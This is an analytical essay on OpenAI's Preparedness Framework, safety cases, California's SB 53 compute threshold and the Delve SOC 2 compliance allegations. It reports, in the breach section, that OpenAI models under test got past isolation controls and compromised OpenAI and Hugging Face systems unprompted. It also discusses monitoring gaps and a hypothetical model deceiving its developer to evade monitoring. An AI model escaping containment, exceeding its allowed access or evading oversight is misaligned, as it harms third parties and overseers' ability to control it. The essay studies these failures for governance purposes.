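OpenAI has revised its framework far less often than Anthropic. It published the Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. It was still applying the second version's definitions in August 2026, when it announced a rewrite. By then the framework's scope was more outdated than its thresholds. Most of its checks came before release, and in 2026 an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still testing it.

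### The versions of 2023 and 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were all Medium or below, and could keep developing it only if they were all High or below.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical capability levels, because the company had not used Low and Medium in running the system. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has Critical capability if it brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches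 High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
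| What High requires | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium; tighter security | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; security controls during development |
| What Critical requires | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified what would be good enough |
| Tests during training | Before, during and after training | At a checkpoint that OpenAI selects, if its forecasts justify one |
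| Use by staff | No separate rule | Covers significant internal agents; extra safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability |

OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework in 2025 and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a watch list called Research Categories. It also split model autonomy into three parts and kept only one of them, self-improvement, as a full category. Anyone maintaining a tool built on the 2023 version would have had to reclassify the old autonomy results, much as they would have after Anthropic split its threshold for AI research.

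### How far each version reached before release

The 2023 version was fairly explicit about training. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests as often as needed, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. It also described a scenario in which staff forecast, six months ahead, that a model in training would reach Critical risk for cybersecurity, and the company paused training until safeguards were in place.

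Everyday use by OpenAI's own staff was harder to classify as either deployment or development. A footnote explained deployment as release "for external impact" and development as work to enhance the technology, so a lawyer at OpenAI who uses an unreleased model to draft a contract is doing neither.

In 2025 OpenAI tied the framework's scope to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards did not address. This included significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), even if only staff used them. But OpenAI dropped the fixed trigger for tests during training. It would instead pick a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) to test if it expected the model might pose a severe risk before release.

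The revision therefore covered internal use better but left more of the testing during training to OpenAI's discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) inside the company, but called the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. It also objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

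OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger. In the 2025 version of the framework, it warned that a model with High cyber capability that could also work autonomously for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It required safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but a test of an unreleased model does not clearly count as a deployment.

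### The breach and the Astra designation

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, and nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

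OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor some other runs in which models used tools.

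A second model, Astra, added to the pressure, though it was still in development and had no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, whereas the 2023 scenario had allowed for six months' warning.

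OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. After the breach, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back a larger run until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

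Between those two announcements, on 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had still called the framework "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document and that most of it dated from 2023. Constantin reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

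The 2025 revision was more extensive than "most of it" suggests, but the phrase fairly describes the threshold that Astra crossed. In 2023 a Critical model had to be able to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI narrowed this in 2025 to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and otherwise barely changed the definition, which still worked well enough in 2026 to single out Astra.

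It is less clear who was looking after the framework. OpenAI gave that job to its Preparedness team in 2023. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### A standard that OpenAI had not written

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

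The company worked out its requirements in August, while part of its research was paused. It required stronger isolation for any job that ran model-written code, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff reviewed each paused workload to decide whether it could resume.

An engineer encoding the 2025 rule could easily have stored the halt, but would have had no condition to enter for lifting it. Taken literally, the halt might also have blocked the safety and alignment work that OpenAI chose to move first to its secure environments. The 2023 version made an exception for development that improved safety, but the 2025 entries for Critical models do not repeat it.

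Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls. Whether OpenAI honoured the halt depends on whether those controls count as the specified safeguards. A sympathetic reader would say they do, but a critic would say that the company set its own conditions just when it needed to meet them, which a framework written in advance is supposed to prevent.

### Safety cases for training runs

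On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a much earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI wants the argument before training as well as before deployment, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

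A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run if, for instance, a newly discovered vulnerability undermines the case.

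OpenAI was still introducing these guidelines when it published them. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

Software could handle the vetoes, the automatic pause and the list of runs that depend on each safety case. It could not judge the argument in a safety case, and, as with Anthropic's risk reports, a field could be marked "safety case approved" even if the argument was weak. The dissent report gives some protection against this if the person writing it has the time and standing to object.

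*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety assurance normally runs from the start of development until the system is retired. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system, and if they draw it too narrowly, the safety argument will omit some risks. A boundary around the released product would have left out the research environment in which OpenAI tested its models. Long, a doctoral student working among safety assurance researchers at the University of York, thinks it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work for it at all.

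OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify the new practices. By 5 December, 109 days after announcing that it would change its Preparedness Framework, it does not appear to have published a rewritten version. A compliance tool faithfully applying the published text during those months would have enforced rules that OpenAI already considered insufficient. The rules would have been frozen even with no lag between the text and the software, because the text had not been updated to reflect the changed reasons behind them.

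### A release gate during the breach

Suppose OpenAI had implemented the 2025 version in a tool with a single gate before release. Nobody had asked to release the model, so the gate would have stayed closed throughout the breach and the dashboard would have shown no failure. It might even have shown progress, since the framework required capability tests and the team was running one.

Those tests are dangerous. To measure what an attacker could get out of a model, the 2025 version calls for testing a variant that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds and has the best available tools. A lab therefore has to do some of its riskiest pre-release work to get the evidence needed to open a release gate.

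OpenAI says its later tests indicate that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the company already had effective safeguards but was not using them at the stage where they were needed. It could not have turned them all on, because refusals would have spoiled the measurement, but monitoring would not have interfered with the test.

A more careful engineer might have added a gate before each test. The obvious way for the gate to identify dangerous tests would be to look up the model's recorded capability level. Since OpenAI had underestimated this model, the record would probably have contained the same mistake, and the gate would have let the test begin without monitoring.

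A rule that required monitoring for every run with tools, regardless of the model, would not have depended on that estimate. Software could have enforced it well, because comparing running jobs with monitored jobs would have exposed the gap. But someone would first have had to write the rule and accept the extra computing it required. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

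Better software alone would therefore have done little. Monitoring was off because of the underestimate, and an underestimate could have that effect because the framework left so much of the period before release to judgement. OpenAI's new rule reduces this reliance on judgement but does not remove it. Monitoring is now compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model). A new model could still go unmonitored if staff wrongly judged it less capable than Sol.

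However, encoding the framework could have made its scope slower to correct. An engineer can change a threshold by editing a value, but extending a release tool to cover training means creating a record for every run, connecting the tool to the research systems, and finding people to answer its alerts. Under OpenAI's new arrangements, staff should pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A database of approvals cannot pause activity in this way. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page lists as a way "to track and stop AI workloads". That sounds much closer to what was needed in response to the breach.

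### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a separate document for legal compliance. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. It also covers persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the older document, under the name "harmful manipulation".

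The framework's processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A compliance team could reasonably read that wording as either covering or excluding a breach during testing.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI would have the most reason to encode its legal document. A tool built from the May text would probably have centred on release. Less than three months after that text, OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI's legal department would have to oversee any change that widened the document's scope, and the company would have to publish its reasons within 30 days if the change was material. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document also relies on legal thresholds of computing power to determine which models it covers.

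## The 10^26-operation threshold in law

The scope of OpenAI's legal framework depends partly on a number in a statute. SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion) to train it. Legislators set that number before any vendor could have encoded it in compliance software, so if it is out of date, the cause is the law rather than the software. That makes the threshold a useful comparison for cases where the effects of law and software are hard to separate.

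### From a stopgap to a statute

The 10^26-operation threshold entered US policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, which the order required the Secretary to update regularly. The department had not finalised any when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

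California kept the stopgap threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used it, and SB 53 does too, repeating the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". According to the California State Assembly, committee amendments in July 2025 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the definition of a large developer. By September, legislators had raised that to $500 million but left the computing threshold unchanged.

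The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The EU's threshold is also less rigid, because a developer can argue that its model is an exception and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

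### What the number counts

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common estimate of the operations in a pretraining run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold.

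In the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the count includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. The count does not include the computing power used to run the model for customers. The statute also does not specify how to treat a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, which benefits from the larger model's training without repeating it.

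A developer can estimate how many operations training will take from the planned size of the model and its data, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. If the threshold measured what models can do, the developer would have to build and test a model to find out. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, when reviewing the law's definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that it will be covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

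Computing power does well on the first two criteria and rather badly on the third. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but later wrote in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that several of them probably fell below 10^26. Outsiders have to estimate the number from prices, chips and guesses about how efficiently a company uses those chips, and small errors in these inputs multiply.

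### The scoping question in a tool

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises developers to consider whether their models and revenue meet the law's definitions. An engineer could turn this advice into a field for the number of operations and a rule that marks any model above 10^26 as "covered".

Compliance software needs separate fields for the company and the model, because the statute has a separate test for each. A company is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a frontier model, or has started training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The definition has no time limit, so one such model is enough. But the framework has to cover only the company's *frontier models*, and the company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified one. Storing only the company's status would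 extend these duties to every model, while checking only the models now on sale might wrongly exempt the company.

A model's status can also change when a developer keeps training it and releases the result under a new name. The operations add up, so a routine update could bring the total above 10^26. The tool would need to record which model each release was built on.

### Frontier models below the line

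In October 2025, law firms worried that the threshold would apply too broadly. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected that more models could cross it as computing technology advanced and investment continued, which would bring more developers under the law.

Fourteen months later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributes the low counts to rapid progress in algorithms. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, clarified that the counts include training after pretraining.

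Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. The word "most" in the disclosure implies that at least one of the year's models used 10^26 operations or more, and Nesov points out that this is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having done so. An unreleased model or an unfinished run of that size would also count. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, and it has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

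If a smaller Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, Anthropic would not have to apply the safety framework that SB 53 requires to that model, or summarise its risk assessments when releasing it. If the model deceived Anthropic to get around its monitoring, the law would encourage the company to report the incident but would not require it. The law's whistleblower protections are broader and cover the risks of all foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data). Anthropic publishes safety documentation for its models anyway, so the practical loss is small for now. A new company that reached the frontier without ever planning a run above 10^26 operations would escape the law completely, however high its revenue.

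### How fast a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A result that once took 10^26 operations would then take a sixth as many after one year, and after three years

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23.

Three years is roughly the time between Biden's order and Kaplan's disclosure. The estimate is uncertain and strongly affects the answer. The first row below uses the threefold growth from Anthropic's example of normal progress, and the last uses a deliberately high guess.

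| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The calculation assumes that the gain is the same every year, that developers can use the new methods, and that "the same result" means the same score on benchmarks, which may not track the ability to do harm. It also assumes that the gain is as large for small training runs as for big ones, which is doubtful because many improvements help more as training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design might cut the computation needed by only a tenth at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient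 at 10^25. A developer with a small budget would then need more than 4.6 × 10^23 operations to match the old result.

Nesov gives a reason to think the threshold is still useful. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's new methods are three times as efficient, a competitor using those methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how the threshold can still cover the strongest models while missing slightly weaker ones.

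Whether that counts as failure depends on the threshold's purpose. If it marks a fixed level of danger, it should have fallen steeply since 2023. But SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and in the bill's findings the legislature expressed a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies. A threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 would bring in many models far from the frontier. The legislature foresaw that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and left them to a future law. Kaplan's disclosure is a problem even if the threshold is meant to cover only frontier models, because some of the models below it were at the frontier.

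### Who can change the number

| Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 in the 2023 executive order | The Secretary of Commerce | By defining new conditions, until the president revoked the order |
| 10^26 in SB 53 | The California Legislature | By passing a bill for the governor to sign |
| 10^25 in the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | By a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council have three months to block, or six if they extend the period |
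| A capability threshold in a company's own framework | The company | Immediately, with a published justification within 30 days if the change is material and the framework is the one SB 53 requires |

California considered faster ways to update its rules. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the bill's computing thresholds by regulation, and the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency had not acted by January 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California State Assembly records that amendments replaced this power with an annual report to the Legislature.

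The first report is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, although it must also assess recent evidence. If the Legislature acted on the report in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the comments closed. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would increase about 17-fold over those 19 months. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote.

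A threshold that is slow to change has advantages. The definition determines who faces SB 53's penalties, and a company planning a training run needs to know the rules before it buys the chips. An official who could change the threshold alone could also raise it under pressure from industry. Still, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) predicts that early choices, including which companies the law covers, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

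New legislation may make the 10^26-operation threshold less important before anyone revises it. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The threshold would matter much less if the rules covered every developer. The Legislature would have to enact them, though, and Newsom leaves office in January. Congress could also intervene, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national floor for AI legislation.

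### Telling legal freezing from freezing by software

An employee with only a printed copy of SB 53 would classify a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations as outside the definition, just as a compliance tool would, so the software adds nothing to the problem. The tool is not outdated for applying 10^26, because that is still the law, and a vendor that quietly substituted a better number would be giving its customers bad legal advice.

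If the Legislature lowered the threshold and the tool kept the old one, the software would lag behind the law. A long delay would be hard to excuse, since only one value would have to change.

Software can also apply the legal threshold to decisions that the law leaves to the company. Suppose an engineer uses the "covered" field to decide which models get a biology evaluation. The company's voluntary policy may call for that evaluation regardless of computing power, but the software creates no task for a model below 10^26 operations, and nobody notices that one is missing.

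### Perplexity as an alternative

Computing power measures what goes into training, so it misses improvements in how well developers use that power. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that labs pay attention to how well a model predicts text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

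Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits voluntarily, not that SB 53 impose them. The limits would be based on loss and other measurements, and a lab would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would not loosen each time somebody found a more efficient way to train.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, because it describes the raw model after pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit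 set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

The scores come from tests run under different conditions, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, but those differences can't easily explain a 22-point gap between models with the same loss.

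Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Labs currently measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so a lab near the limit could choose text that is harder for its model to predict. An outside auditor could prevent that by using a secret, standard set of texts. But auditors could do little about a lab that pretrained a smaller model and made up the difference with heavier reinforcement learning, because its reported loss would be accurate. Kaplan warns that this could make models less safe. The objection is strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements.

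Perplexity would probably be a worse statutory threshold than 10^26 operations. Developers can forecast it before training, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the raw model, and it leaves out the reinforcement learning that SB 53 already counts. Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model's capabilities with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what legislators worry about, but they are much harder to turn into a yes-or-no field, and a developer could not complete the first two until it had trained the model.

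## SOC 2 automation and the Delve allegations

Companies have used compliance software for security certification for years, so it offers evidence that is not yet available for frontier frameworks. In the United States, the usual document is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls a company has chosen for itself meet a set of broad criteria. SB 53 similarly sets the topics and leaves the content to the company. Many companies now get their SOC 2 controls from a software vendor. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused one vendor, Delve, of also supplying the accountants' conclusions.

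### What the accountant examines

SOC reports date from 2011. Cloud providers and payroll processors use them to reassure business customers about their data, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add the others.

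A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, commonly three to twelve months, and also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked during it. For both types, the company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant then designs tests, examines evidence, and reports the results and an opinion.

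In *Delve into compliance theatre*, a podcast episode on the affair, McKenzie describes how an auditor might test a company's claim that it recovers the laptop of everyone who leaves. The auditor asks how many people left during the period, hears that it was 117, picks nine of them from the list and asks what happened to each laptop. The usual response is "a brief silence and then some terrified Slack messaging". The company may have believed its claim, and the test is useful because somebody checks it.

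A SOC 2 report covers less than many buyers assume. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that it attests only that specific controls worked during a limited period and was never meant to guarantee security. Accountants don't use the word "compliance" in these examinations, although vendors routinely promise it.

### A requirement that spreads through contracts

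No law requires a SOC 2 report. McKenzie explains that the demand usually starts with a large company that has promised, as one of its own controls, to use only suppliers with SOC 2 reports. It asks all its suppliers for reports, because asking only the five that matter most would mean documenting exceptions for the rest. Those suppliers may then ask their own suppliers for reports.

Asking suppliers for SOC 2 reports used to require an employee who emailed questionnaires all day. Purchasing software now lets a company turn on the request for every supplier, and a start-up may face it when selling a $15,000 trial to another start-up. McKenzie's own company, which has no SOC 2 report, received a request in early 2026, and he hints that nobody involved in hiring him knew about it.

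This spread makes it hard to isolate the effect of compliance software. A start-up that buys a standard set of controls might have taken the same shortcuts with a spreadsheet, because it may be responding to a contract, to a purchasing system that records only whether a report exists, or to an auditor who prefers familiar paperwork.

### How open criteria become a shared template

Under one SOC 2 criterion, the board of directors should be independent of management and oversee the company's internal controls. A bank and a start-up with three directors could reasonably meet the criterion in different ways. A vendor selling to hundreds of start-ups would probably encode it as a control such as "the board reviews security once a year", with a field for the date and a place to upload the minutes. To save customers time, the vendor might add a template for the minutes.

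The vendor repeats this for the other criteria. Where it can connect to a customer's systems, it also adds automatic tests, such as one that checks whether every account requires a second login factor. A new customer therefore starts with a control list, policies and tests that the vendor wrote before knowing anything about the customer.

Customers can edit these defaults, but editing takes work. In *Delve*, the anonymous post behind the allegations, DeepDelver (2026) says that correcting Delve's default policies would have taken the writer's employer a full week. The employer adopted them unchanged, although staff knew that they described safeguards the company lacked. It also accepted ten default risks as its risk assessment. If hundreds of companies did the same, their security programmes would be nearly identical on paper.

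Some of this convergence is intentional. McKenzie describes SOC 2 as a low bar for routine competence, and almost any company should encrypt its laptops and close the accounts of people who leave. He also notes that a cryptocurrency firm worries about stolen keys, while a company that stores customers' files worries about illegal images. A shared list covers the common risks well, but each company has to add its unusual ones itself.

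Frontier developers would have more to lose from convergence. Their frameworks differ partly because nobody knows which tests best reveal a dangerous capability, and the differences let them learn from one another. If several labs adopted one vendor's default evaluations, they would all have the same gaps in their testing. A lab that replaced a default would then have to explain to outsiders why it had departed from the norm, so the vendor's market share would discourage labs from making changes.

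### What the anonymous post alleges

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company promised to use AI agents to get customers through certification in days. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers.

In December 2025, an anonymous sender told several hundred of those customers by email that a public spreadsheet had exposed their draft audit reports. Kaushik confirmed that the spreadsheet had been public by mistake, but assured customers that their reports were still valid. On 18 March 2026, DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former customer, published a long analysis of the leaked files.

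DeepDelver counts 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 259 of them Type II. One clumsy sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494. Ordinary templates could explain shared descriptions, so the more serious allegation concerns the parts only an auditor may write. Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's favourable opinion while the spaces for the customer's business description and signature were still blank. DeepDelver says several customers' finished reports matched their drafts except for the auditor's signature.

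The results themselves look implausible. All 259 Type II reports state that the auditor could not test four controls because the relevant event never happened. No customer had a security incident, changed its key personnel or lost a client of its own. Suppose that each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping all of its clients during the period, and that the companies' fortunes were independent. The chance that all 259 kept them would be

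0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or less than two in a million. Even with a 99 percent chance for each company, it would be only about 7 percent. The calculation doesn't reveal who wrote the sentence, but it makes it very unlikely that an auditor checked its truth 259 times.

The files also contain some evidence about freezing. DeepDelver found that the reports fell into batches, each separated from the next by a small correction to the shared text. In early August 2025, somebody added a missing "The" to a sentence about organisation charts, and every later report included it. A central library can therefore spread a revision to everyone at once, as defenders of encoding argue. But the same reports all kept the phrase "because there no security incidents", which is missing a verb. The template was easy to change, so the software didn't prevent anyone from correcting the phrase. Apparently nobody who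 could change it had read the sentence carefully or cared about the mistake.

### Delve's denial and what templates can explain

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the opinions. In a blog post of 20 March, reported by Sherry in *The Delve Scandal* for the business magazine Inc., the company attributed the similarities to common practice. It argued that most modern platforms let clients adopt "a fixed control set based on widely accepted standards", and that its templates were starting points that customers had to review and finish.

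About two weeks later, Kaushik published a fuller statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He alleges that an attacker bought the product under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He says the post contains fabrications and presents screenshots out of context, but concedes that Delve grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to".

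The table separates ordinary use of templates from the conduct that DeepDelver alleges.

| Item | Ordinary template use | DeepDelver's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | The vendor suggests a list and the company edits it | Clients received the same list whatever their systems |
| Policies | The company changes a draft to match what it does | The drafts claimed safeguards that Delve's process never put in place |
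| Board minutes | A form shows the board what to record | Delve supplied finished minutes of meetings that never happened |
| Staff checks | The tool reminds staff to complete them | Delve marked checks as passed for staff who had done nothing |
| Test results | The auditor may reuse a test but records a fresh result | Drafts contained results before clients had described their systems |
| Opinion | The auditor adopts standard wording after examining the evidence | Delve wrote the opinion and the auditor signed it |

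Delve's explanation works reasonably well for the first two rows. It might also cover the minutes, if customers understood that they were looking at a sample. It does not explain how a test could have a result before it took place. Delve says it doesn't sign reports, but it could still have drafted the conclusions that others signed. Kaushik's December email described the exposed spreadsheet as an "internal audit automation document", and in his later statement he announced a halt to "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Delve therefore had some automation of this kind, although neither phrase proves that it wrote auditors' conclusions.

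An innocent explanation is still possible. The auditors might have given Delve their standard text to save typing, intending to correct it wherever the evidence required. The matching final reports count against this, but DeepDelver selected those examples. DeepDelver is anonymous and may have a commercial motive; Sherry notes speculation about a link to a competitor. McKenzie finds the allegations credible and discloses that his podcast has carried advertisements for Vanta, another compliance start-up.

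Customers' reactions support the milder allegations better than the severe ones. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, began an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Those gaps fit the claim about inaccurate policies but don't establish who wrote the auditors' opinions. Gazetteer SF contacted all eleven clients named in the post, and none of the few that replied stood by Delve. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Press coverage from that spring mentions no criminal charge, lawsuit or licensing action against Delve or its auditors, and Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven.

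### Auditors who find their clients through a vendor

A company that wants a SOC 2 report normally pays the accountant who audits it, which gives the accountant a reason to be lenient. An accountant can survive losing one disappointed client, but one who gets most clients through a single vendor has more to lose, because the vendor could stop making referrals after a few failed audits.

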